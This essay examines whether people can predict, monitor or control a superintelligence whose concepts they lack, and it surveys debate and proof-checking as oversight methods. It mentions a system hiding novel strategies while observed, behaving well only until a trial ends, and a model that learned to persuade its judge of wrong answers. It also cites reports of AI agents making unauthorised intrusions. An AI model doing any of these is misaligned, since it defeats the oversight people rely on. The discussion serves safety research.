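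You would therefore suspect a trap if Deep Blue gave up its queen, but if RandomBlue did, you would take it. RandomBlue is a weaker player than you are, because you would always play the move you thought best, while it sometimes plays one you thought was terrible.

With unlimited time, you could predict the result of Deep Blue's game by calculating its exact moves. Without it, you have to infer the result from the fact that Deep Blue is trying to win and is very good at chess. Yudkowsky compares this to getting a lift to the airport from a friend in a city you don't know. You can't predict each turn, but you know you will end up at the airport. If you didn't know where your friend wanted to go, you could predict only that he would get there. People may be in the same position with a superintelligence, able to predict that it will achieve its goals without knowing what they are.

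The chess forecast also relies on a complete list of moves. Even a beginner who knows only the rules can give each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37, and over many games moves will be played about as often as these forecasts predict. Premise 4 is about options that aren't on the list, which RandomBlue could never play.

### When the list of options is incomplete

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. Arbital gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program, who can't imagine everything the program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over.

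Uncontainability is most likely in what Yudkowsky calls rich domains. A domain is rich for us if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to find all the best strategies, and if we don't understand it well enough to rule things out absolutely. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and symmetry cuts that to a number a patient child could work through. Even a superintelligent opponent couldn't find a surprising way to beat someone who had done so.

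This holds only if the program can do nothing but make moves in the game. Arbital gives the fictional example of a program that, instead of playing on the board, uses its own transistors as a radio to get online and pays a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Something milder happened in an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. An evolutionary program was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but one of its circuits worked as a radio instead and picked up a signal from nearby computers.

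Any game is part of a rich domain if the player can affect the world outside the game. Most programs can't do so usefully. A novice is right to feel safe from a chess program, because it only compares chess moves. Nobody could rely on the same reasoning for a general system whose model of the world includes the computer it runs on and the people in the building.

### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

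In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the chess argument into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. So nobody can precisely and consistently predict what it will do, even if they know its final goals.

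The proof doesn't mention concepts, so, like the original chess argument, it gives no special support to the idea that alien concepts are the obstacle. It also allows many forecasts. For example, people can predict that a superintelligence will answer 56 if someone asks for seven times eight, because they already know the best answer. The word "consistently" matters too, because a forecaster who predicted each step correctly nine times in ten would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of getting forty in a row right, if the errors were independent, so she could be useful for predicting the next step but almost useless for predicting the whole plan.

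A forecast that uses more time or computing power might also succeed where a quick one fails. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says only that people can't predict a superhuman chess program's moves "without machine aid", and a reader there objected that anyone could work through Deep Blue's program on paper. That would take centuries by hand, but a second Deep Blue could do it as quickly as the first, and a faster one could have the answer in advance. Predicting a superintelligence this way would require running another superintelligence with the same information.

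Yampolskiy collects examples of what may stay predictable about a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected one to spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because most goals are easier to achieve with more matter and energy. He also suggested that we could use its makers' values to predict what it would build. The first forecast depends much less on what the system wants than the second, which assumes that its makers will manage to give it their values.

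People can also recognise a type of action without knowing what it is for. Yudkowsky imagines finding a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the pipes need to keep their shape and that the cables carry electricity efficiently, even if we had no idea what the machine did. In the same way, people might predict that a superintelligence will seek more electricity long before they understand how it uses that electricity. The prediction could still miss a source of energy that nobody has thought of.

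Another of Yampolskiy's examples partly answers Wolfram's argument that the behavior of many systems can only be worked out step by step. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. They found that some automata whose details have to be worked out this way still follow a simple, predictable pattern when you look at blocks of cells. A superintelligence's large-scale effects may sometimes be predictable for the same reason, but the predictable effects may not be the ones people care about.

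### A probability for everything else

A forecaster can admit that her list of hypotheses is incomplete by reserving some probability for "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, a term from Abner Shimony's 1970 work. Reserving it keeps her from giving a true explanation a prior of zero just because she hasn't thought of it.

The difficulty comes when she gets new evidence. Let $C$ be the catch-all, $L$ the explanations on her list taken together, and $E$ the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, gives

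$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(E \mid C)\,P(C) + P(E \mid L)\,P(L)}$$

Here $P(E \mid C)$ is the catch-all's likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the true explanation is something she hasn't thought of.

A driver whose car won't start gives 90 per cent probability to a flat battery, an empty tank or a worn-out starter motor, and 10 per cent to something else. Then she notices a small key symbol flashing on the dashboard. She thinks the faults on her list would make it flash only one time in a hundred. If she guesses that "something else" would make it flash half the time, the probability of "something else" rises from 10 to 85 per cent. If she guesses one time in a hundred, it stays at 10. She has no good way to choose between these guesses, because "something else" includes immobiliser faults, which might well make a key symbol flash, and many other faults that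 wouldn't.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, reviews the philosophers who have despaired of finding the right number. Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability" and suggested leaving the catch-all out of the calculation. The driver can still compare explanations on her list, since the catch-all cancels out when she asks how much likelier a flat battery is than an empty tank. But she can't say whether either is likely to be the true cause. With a superintelligence, people mostly want to know whether the true answer is on their list at all.

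de Canson thinks that the despair is unjustified and that an ordinary Bayesian should keep the catch-all. Her example is someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems, and who has never heard of short stories. On her view, when this person learns about short stories, no possibility appears from nowhere. The person just becomes able to pick one out of what used to be an undivided remainder. This is a good defence of the catch-all's coherence. It doesn't tell the driver how often an unknown fault makes a key symbol flash.

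### How beliefs change when a new idea arrives

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for what should happen to a person's other beliefs when she thinks of something new. It is called reverse Bayesianism, and it tells her to keep the old explanations in the same proportions. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, state it for any two incompatible possibilities $A$ and $B$ that she already took seriously:

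$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)}$$

$P$ is her probability before the new idea and $P^{+}$ her probability after it. Another driver, who has no catch-all, assigns 60 per cent to a flat battery, 30 to an empty tank and 10 to a worn-out starter motor. A friend tells her about immobilisers, and she assigns them 20 per cent. By this rule, the other probabilities fall to 48, 24 and 8 per cent, and a flat battery is still twice as likely as an empty tank.

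The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson show that learning of a new possibility can rationally change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. Suppose you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then somebody points out that they may be planning your birthday party. An affair now seems less likely compared with ordinary friendship, and you haven't been irrational. The same thing happens in science. Physicists in 1904 could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, and hearing about special relativity changed their answer.

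Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines how a rational person's beliefs should respond to a new idea. This makes a superintelligence's new concept a bigger problem than a possibility we overlooked. The concept might change which of our existing explanations we believe, and we couldn't calculate that change before we had the concept.

But people can expect to be surprised, and can act on that expectation. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this on a large scale, and its possible side effects are mostly unknown. A policymaker might prefer the plan under every outcome she can describe and still reasonably reject it. Suppose she assigns a 90 per cent probability to those outcomes, with an average value of +10, and 10 per cent to something she hasn't thought of, with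 an average value of −120. The plan's expected value is then 9 − 12, or −3. She might base the −120 on the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies.

Her catch-all covers only the possibilities she suspects she has missed. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a larger one that covers every other way the world could be. They also defend a principle that they call Awareness Reflection, which links her present beliefs to those she expects to have later:

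$$P(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[P^{+}(A)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average of the probabilities she thinks she might give $A$ once she knows more possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to arrive at each probability. If she expects to be more worried about the particles after she learns what her catch-all contains, she should be more worried now.

The principle applies only if nothing else alters her judgement in the meantime. Steele and Stefánsson exclude, for example, mind-altering drugs and experiences that transform a person's whole outlook. Lessons from a superintelligence might have to be excluded too, because if it were good enough at persuasion, a person's later confidence could reflect that skill rather than the truth of what it taught.

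### Unconceived alternatives in science

A policymaker who looks at past technologies is using a track record to estimate something she can't describe. The philosopher Kyle Stanford used the track record of scientific theories this way in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they can think of. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals that were about equally well supported by the evidence and were accepted by later scientists.

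Stanford draws many of his cases from the study of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parents' traits to the children. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered the alternative, that parents and children are alike because they develop from the same inherited material. August Weismann thought of that a generation later, but he believed that a cell turns into skin or muscle because it receives only part of the material. On Stanford's account, he overlooked the possibility that every cell keeps all of it.

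Stanford infers that today's fundamental theories probably also have good rivals that nobody has conceived. Critics answer that science now employs far more people, who search more systematically, and that many old discoveries, such as the circulation of the blood, have never had a serious rival. Both replies have some force, and a handful of well-chosen cases can't show how often scientists miss alternatives. But the cases do suggest reserving more probability for unconceived rivals to theories about things nobody can observe directly than for unconceived rivals to the claim that the heart pumps blood.

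Stanford's argument supports the view that a superintelligence would quickly find important ideas that humans have missed. It gives no reason to think that people couldn't understand them, since people eventually came up with all the ideas in his examples. It also counts against the broadest reading of premise 4, because Stanford makes a reasonable forecast about theories he can't name.

### The Good–Turing estimate

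Sometimes a track record yields an actual number. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this while they worked on German ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Imagine that observers have recorded 100 strategies from an AI system and sorted them into types. Some types came up many times, but 30 of the 100 strategies were the only examples of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next strategy will be of a new type is

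$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{30}{100} = 30\%$$

$N$ is the number of observations, and $N_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once.

Someone who had seen 99 of the 100 strategies in the record would find the remaining one new only if it was the only one of its type. That is true of 30 of the 100 strategies. The next strategy should therefore be new about 30% of the time, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

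This is a direct counterexample to premise 4, because the observers have a sensible probability for something they have never seen and may be unable to imagine. They don't know what it will be, though, or how much it will matter. A 1 per cent chance of a new way to break into a bank could matter more than a 30 per cent chance of a new way to lay out a spreadsheet.

The answer also depends on how observers define a type. AlphaGo's move 37 in Go, a shoulder hit on the fifth line, was probably new if they separate fifth-line shoulder hits from fourth-line ones, but not if they count all shoulder hits as one type. Observers can sort strategies only with the concepts they have, so they may mistake a machine's new idea for a familiar one and underestimate how often new ideas appear.

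The estimate fails when the source changes. Suppose the record contains ten types of strategy, each of which came up ten times. No type came up just once, so the estimate is zero. If the system then works out a new concept and starts using it in everything it does, the true chance of a new type becomes 100 per cent, and nothing in the record could have shown this in advance. Recursive self-improvement would produce changes of this kind. A system could also deliberately make the estimate too low by repeating familiar strategies while people were watching and saving unfamiliar ones for later.

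Observers could count upgrades instead of strategies. If six of the last ten upgrades had produced a new type of strategy, observers might estimate about a 60 per cent chance that the next one would too. But this assumes that the next upgrade will resemble the last ten, and that assumption would become less accurate with each upgrade if the system were getting better at improving itself.

### Limits on what any agent can do

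Some forecasts follow from how the world works rather than from a record of the agent's behaviour. Yudkowsky gives the example of turning lead into gold. A lead atom has 82 protons and a gold atom has 79, so chemical reactions can't turn one into the other, because they rearrange electrons without changing the number of protons.

This rules out one method, but the result may still be possible by another. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported in 2025 that they had turned lead into gold by sending lead nuclei past each other at nearly the speed of light, which occasionally knocked out three protons. Between 2015 and 2018 they made about 29 trillionths of a gram. An alchemist who had proved that chemicals would never turn lead into gold would have been wrong to conclude that nobody would ever do it.

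Other limits apply to the results an AI can achieve. Light takes at least three minutes to get from Mars to Earth, and as far as anyone knows, no signal travels faster. So if something goes wrong on Mars, a superintelligence on Earth can't find out any sooner, whatever concepts it has. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought that ruling out possibilities like this was one way to make useful predictions about a world with superhuman AI.

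Yudkowsky's page *strong uncontainability* also cites the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe, as weak evidence that even the most advanced agents cannot travel faster than light. If they could, a civilisation in a distant galaxy could have reached us, and its absence would be even more puzzling.

The size of this effect depends on how likely it is that other civilisations exist. Suppose they certainly exist, and that faster-than-light travel initially has a 50 per cent chance of being possible. Suppose also that the chance of our not having seen them is 10 per cent if they can travel faster than light and 50 per cent if they can't. Our failure to see them then lowers the probability that faster-than-light travel is possible from 50 to about 17 per cent. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that we are alone, the probability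 falls only to about 42 per cent, because if we are alone we would see no one whether or not such travel is possible.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the apparent paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses for quantities that are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. For example, if a galaxy has a 90 per cent chance of containing no civilisations and a 10 per cent chance of containing a thousand, the average is a hundred, but the galaxy is probably empty. With realistic uncertainties, they find a substantial probability that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe. Our failure to observe alien civilisations is therefore very weak evidence about superintelligence.

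### Chaos

Chaos limits how far ahead any agent can predict certain systems. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to completely different results. Heninger and Johnson (2023) use the weather as an example in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Detailed simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical average for the time of year.

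If an error doubles every $\tau$ days, starts at size $\delta$ and spoils the forecast when it reaches size $\Delta$, the forecast lasts for

$$t = \tau \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

days. With a doubling time of one day and a starting error a thousandth of the size that spoils the forecast, this comes to ten days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend it to twenty days, and instruments a million times more accurate to thirty. A forecast for a hundred days would need instruments about 10²⁷ times more accurate. Heninger and Johnson argue that quantum uncertainty makes some of the error impossible to remove, so at some point no amount of intelligence helps.

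People can therefore predict that a superintelligence won't base a plan on knowing next year's weather day by day, even if they know nothing else about the plan. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which an AI's remark slightly changes your tone of voice in your next conversation, starting a long chain of events that ends in human extinction. Such a chain will almost certainly include a step that nobody could predict.

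The same page contrasts chess, which leaves a lot of room for a better player, with pinball, in which even the cleverest player can't plan a shot through more than a few bounces. A good pinball player can still keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table and react quickly when it comes back. AI Impacts makes a similar point about weather control, which may be possible for someone who adjusts their methods every day. So chaos rules out plans that a superintelligence would have to fix far in advance, but not plans it could correct along the way.

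This also limits how much chaos protects people from manipulation. Networks of neurons can be chaotic, and AI Impacts argues that even a nearly perfect copy of a brain might stop matching the original's detailed activity within about a second. A superintelligence might therefore be unable to test thousands of sentences on a simulation of a particular person and pick the one that works. Human con artists can't do that either, but they still manipulate people by relying on what people in general tend to do, watching the victim's face and changing their story when it isn't working.

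### If our physics is incomplete

All these limits depend on present-day science being right about them, and earlier scientists were wrong about some of the limits they calculated. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably not shone for more than 100 million years, because he knew of no source of energy that could have kept it hot for longer. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, and it gets its energy from nuclear fusion, which nobody had conceived of at the time. Kelvin wrote that his forecast of the Sun's future would fail if there were sources of heat "now unknown to us".

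Kelvin's list of energy sources lacked fusion, but fusion still obeys the principle that energy has to come from somewhere. Similarly, "no agent can do this, because we know of no way to do it" is a much weaker claim than "no agent can do this, because it would create energy from nothing". A superintelligence with new concepts would be most likely to overturn claims of the first kind. The prediction that it won't make gold with chemicals is better supported than those claims, because it comes from a detailed and well-tested account of what chemical reactions do.

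New physics has often turned up in conditions nobody had tested before, such as extreme speeds or the inside of an atom. An AI system with no laboratory would find such physics harder to discover. But there are exceptions, such as radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896 with some uranium salts and a photographic plate he had left in a drawer. Physicists have tested ordinary matter far more thoroughly since then, so a similar surprise is less likely now, though still possible.

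The essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) raises a deeper doubt, that human mathematics may be severely limited because people express it in human language. If so, the laws we use to set limits might be a small part of what there is to know. But they would still have passed every test so far. Einstein's physics replaced Newton's, but it gives almost exactly the same answers for everyday objects, so an engineer can still use Newton's laws to predict whether a bridge will hold.

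## What unforeseen concepts mean for safety plans

Premise 5 holds that conceptual surprises can decide outcomes that matter. This is hard to illustrate, because nobody can describe a plan that depends on a concept no human has. Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* uses an analogy instead. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and asks whether the ants could have done this in a way they would count as a success.

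Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the humans aligned if they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. People usually hope that AI will likewise do what we would want by our concepts. Conitzer assumes that the ants can give the humans any instructions or motives, so the only question is which to choose.

### Ants with human servants

In the first of several imaginary memoirs, humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters, because ants understand bridges and anteaters. The humans never study anything else, so they have no idea what to do when a disease starts killing the ants.

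Letting the humans study is not enough to save the ants. In a later memoir, the humans identify the fungus responsible but are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another, the humans are allowed only to give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease to them.

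The ants could instead let the humans act as they see fit in pursuit of a goal. In Conitzer's example, the goal is the satisfaction of killing anteaters. The humans cover much of the land with anteater farms, then release the anteaters next to the colonies and spear them, but some eat a lot of ants first. The ants would have been better off without humans, but they could not have predicted the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

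If the ants allow only what they recognise, they lose the antifungal, but if they allow more, they depend on having chosen a goal that doesn't lead to something like the farms. Even allowing only what they recognise may not keep them safe, because the humans could lead ants towards an anteater by recognisable steps and then kill the anteater for the satisfaction.

One solution Conitzer considers is for the ants to protect a few "sacred concepts", such as the ant hill, and let the humans change anything else. The humans then fill other planets with laboratories that work on keeping the ants safe from new diseases, meteorites and volcanoes. But the ants can never leave Earth, even if they would have liked to, because living elsewhere might require a slightly different hill. The ants would also have to know what to protect, and if they had no concept of air, they might protect the hill but not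 the air inside it.

The other option is for the humans to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. A council of humans decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. Nobody can ask the ants about this, and Conitzer doubts that there is even a fact about what they would want, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. If the council instead settled for giving the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

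The analogy helps separate these options, but it assumes premise 3. Ants can't learn about fungi, but a person who lacks a concept may only need a teacher. The ants could also judge some actions by their results. If the humans treated three colonies with the antifungal and left three alone, the ants might notice which survived. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, long before anyone could explain how it worked, because patients slept through their operations and woke up afterwards. But a trial can miss harm that comes years later, and a system seeking approval could behave well until the trial ended.

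### A less extreme gap

Conitzer suspects that many superintelligence alignment researchers imagine a smaller gap than the one between humans and ants. They may have in mind a system that understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could still contribute usefully to such a system's decisions with a lot of effort and help.

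He doubts that the gap would stay this small. For that, humans would have to be able to learn everything important, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that they can. As possible counterevidence, he mentions that people still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. Physicists use it anyway, however. Chess grandmasters did learn from AlphaZero's puzzles, which is more consistent with the smaller gap, but chess is a narrow subject and the study was small.

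The system might also far exceed us intellectually but not know what it is like to be human. People could then tell it something it couldn't work out for itself. This would help with decisions about what people want, but not with judging whether an unfamiliar machine is safe.

### Plans that need foresight

Some safety plans require people to foresee what a system might do. Others only require people to recognise whether a proposed action is safe, or to check a particular claim about it. If people can do none of these things, they have to rely on the system's own goals.

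A list of forbidden actions covers only what its writers can foresee, so a new concept can make the list useless even if the AI follows every rule on it. If ants had written such a list for humans, it might have forbidden eating ants or digging up the hill, but it would not have mentioned anteater farms.

Rules about results are more robust than rules about methods. "Never bring an anteater near a colony" would have stopped the humans from releasing the farmed animals, even though the ants had never thought of a farm. Similarly, a physical limit, such as a cap on how much electricity a system may use, covers uses that nobody has imagined, as long as people can measure the electricity. But the ants could not have written a rule against spreading a fungus, because they did not know that fungi were harmful.

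People could instead list what the system may do and forbid everything else. A new concept can't add an action to the list, but the system can use it to find a new way to combine the permitted actions. Fifty permitted actions can form about 98 quadrillion sequences of ten. Nobody could examine them all, and a sequence might be harmful even if each step is harmless on its own.

### Plans that need recognition

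If a person has to approve each action before the system takes it, nobody has to think of the action in advance, but the reviewer does have to judge whether it is safe. The eleventh-century householder with the sketch of an air conditioner could not have judged that, because for all he knew the machine might set his house on fire.

He could refuse anything he doesn't understand. That would leave his house hot, and it would protect him only from plans that look strange, not from a plan whose steps all look ordinary. Any beginner could follow each move of AlphaZero's bishop detour, for example, but a grandmaster didn't see what the moves were for.

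The system could explain its plan, which may be enough if people can learn the missing concept. But the reviewer would have to know that the explanation was honest. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a language model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. They cite a 2024 study in which such explanations helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

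### Checking a claim without understanding it

Zhang and colleagues ask when someone can reasonably accept a powerful system's claim without knowing how the system arrived at it. In their setting, a person with limited time tests small parts of the claim, then accepts it if enough tests succeed and rejects it if any fails.

A method for checking multiplication shows how this can work. Suppose a system multiplies two grids of numbers, each 100 by 100, and gives you the result. Redoing the calculation in the ordinary way takes a million multiplications of single numbers, but you can check it with at most 30,000. You pick a random list of a hundred zeros and ones, multiply it by the second grid and then by the first, and see whether multiplying the original list by the system's grid gives the same answer. If the system's grid is wrong, the two answers will differ at least half the time. After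 five tests with fresh random lists, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 32, however clever the system is and whatever method it used.

More tests are not always better, because people make mistakes. If a reviewer does each test correctly 98 per cent of the time, a true claim has only an 82 per cent chance of passing ten tests. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small tests keeps both kinds of error, rejecting true claims and accepting false ones, within a chosen limit. Their guarantees rely on estimates of how often people make mistakes, but they simulated the process with pairs of language models and did not test any people. The answers that one model accepted from the other without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs but not for others.

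Formal proofs go further, because a computer can check them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that in mathematical discovery, verification is almost no longer a difficulty where an exact test exists and is easy to run. Where there is no such test, people still have to judge whether an idea is new and important. When people had to check every proof by reading it, they also came to understand it, but an exact test doesn't give them that understanding. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* describes a geometry problem that DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved in more than a hundred steps, many of them "extremely tedious to a human reader".

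People still have to decide whether the statement the computer checked is the one they care about. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August. All ten had proofs in Lean, and the assessments identified no main-result error that survived later scrutiny. However, one reviewer thought a passage was too compressed to verify fully. An early audit also raised a plausible objection to a formula about the probability of failure, but that formula was not in the paper. Software had dropped the bar over a letter when it extracted the text, which changed failure to success.

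Proof checking can still work when people lack a concept used in the proof, but not when they lack one needed to write the statement being proved. Suppose a system proves that a program can never send data over a network. The proof may use mathematics that nobody can follow and still be right. But if the people who wrote the statement didn't know that a circuit can act as a radio, the statement won't rule out sending data that way. The method also requires a claim that is definitely true or false, and "this plan will be good for people" may not be one.

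### Debate before a weaker judge

Many claims have no exact test. For these, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges which is right. The judge might be unable to find the flaw in an argument, but the opposing system has a reason to point it out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about the subject. In the main test, participants then read a debate between two copies of the model, each with three turns of up to a hundred words, and chose again. Other participants questioned a single copy, which argued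 for one statement whether or not it was true.

| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The votes gave more weight to confident judges, and both improvements after debates were statistically significant. But the 57.6 per cent corresponds to 53 correct answers out of 92, and someone tossing a coin for each answer would get at least that many right about one time in eleven. So there is good evidence that the debates corrected false beliefs, but not that a single judge ended up much better than chance. Confidence was a useful signal of accuracy. In a larger group that also included people who later discussed the case, the 28 per cent of judges who were at least 85 per cent confident were right three times out of four.

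Weaker AI judges gained less. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Skilful rhetoric can reduce the value of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, fallacies, extra length or a strong early claim that the speaker kept returning to. Together these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

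Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary bad rhetoric might have less effect. But an AI trained to win debates would also keep whatever rhetoric worked. All four tricks have long been familiar, and they still influenced people who were paid extra for the right answer.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when a system does train against a judge by training a model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems and rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The trained model soon learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. When a critic argued against each answer, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. Training with an answer key gave 77.3 per cent,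 so adding the critic recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key.

This worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words balanced the game, but they may have left the critic too little room to explain a complicated objection.

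Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. On one set of visual puzzles, the judge alone solved 12.5 per cent and the stronger model 62.5 per cent. Adding the critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 14 points. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticisms instead of just repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but debate plausibly works only when the judge can test what the debaters say.

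How the advisers argue may also matter. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average, but worsened the results of two stronger groups of judges by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. These figures come from one pair of advisers.

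Oversight becomes harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system overseen grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 per cent. They modelled a process in which trusted systems oversee a stronger one, which then helps to oversee the next. At a gap of 400 points, they estimated the chance of success at 51.7 per cent for debate, 10 per cent for finding a hidden flaw in computer code and 9.4 per cent for a war game. The chances were lower when the system being overseen was stronger.

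None of these experiments tested what happens when the judge lacks a concept that the debaters have. Even a person who doesn't know the history of supersonic aircraft knows what an aircraft is. So people would probably do worse than these modest results when judging truly alien ideas. Debate could still help with a concept that people can learn, because one side could teach it while the other pointed out mistakes in the lesson. That might take weeks instead of three turns of a hundred words. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using methods of this kind in production.

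### Relying on the system's goals

If people can't foresee, recognise or check what a superintelligence does, they have to rely on it having the right goals. If it does, it could use the equivalent of the antifungal without anyone having to understand it. People's lack of a concept would do no harm in itself, but they might be unable to tell if the goals were wrong.

A goal's meaning can also be unclear when the system pursuing it understands the world better than the people who set it. Conitzer mentions that some people care about what happens to ghosts. A system that knows there are no ghosts has to decide what would count as respecting those people's wishes. Some of our other concepts might fit the world just as badly without our knowing it.

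Conitzer thinks a lot depends on moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might be better than we are at discovering them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. It would still have to care about those facts, since a con artist can know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. Conitzer also asks whether we would accept its answer if the right thing turned out to be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

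He suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well might require solving every problem in philosophy. But he doesn't conclude that the task is hopeless. Computer scientists often find good enough solutions to problems they don't expect to solve perfectly, such as finding the shortest delivery route through hundreds of towns.

### Danger without new concepts

An AI system could cause enormous harm with ideas that people already have. Conitzer describes a system that is worse than us in some ways, can't develop new scientific theories and couldn't keep itself running for more than a year, but might still be good enough at engineering to release an organism that kills everyone. He also imagines a system that only imitates people and sometimes makes odd mistakes, but works much faster and on a much larger scale. A thousand copies of a competent hacker, each working fifty times as fast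 as a person, would do about 137 years of work in a day.

The unauthorised intrusions that developers reported in 2026 mostly fit this view, since Anthropic says its models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. But OpenAI reports that its agents also exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability.

This doesn't refute premise 5, since a conceptual surprise could still be decisive, as nuclear weapons would have been against a sixteenth-century army. But the case for caution about AI doesn't depend on that premise. A company that can't stop a system from guessing passwords has a problem even if people can understand all of the system's concepts.

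Before a company gives a system more freedom, it can already run a useful test of whether the system will misuse methods that security experts and biologists know about. A system that fails is dangerous even without any new concepts. Passing doesn't rule out danger, because the system might still use a method that nobody thought to include in the test.
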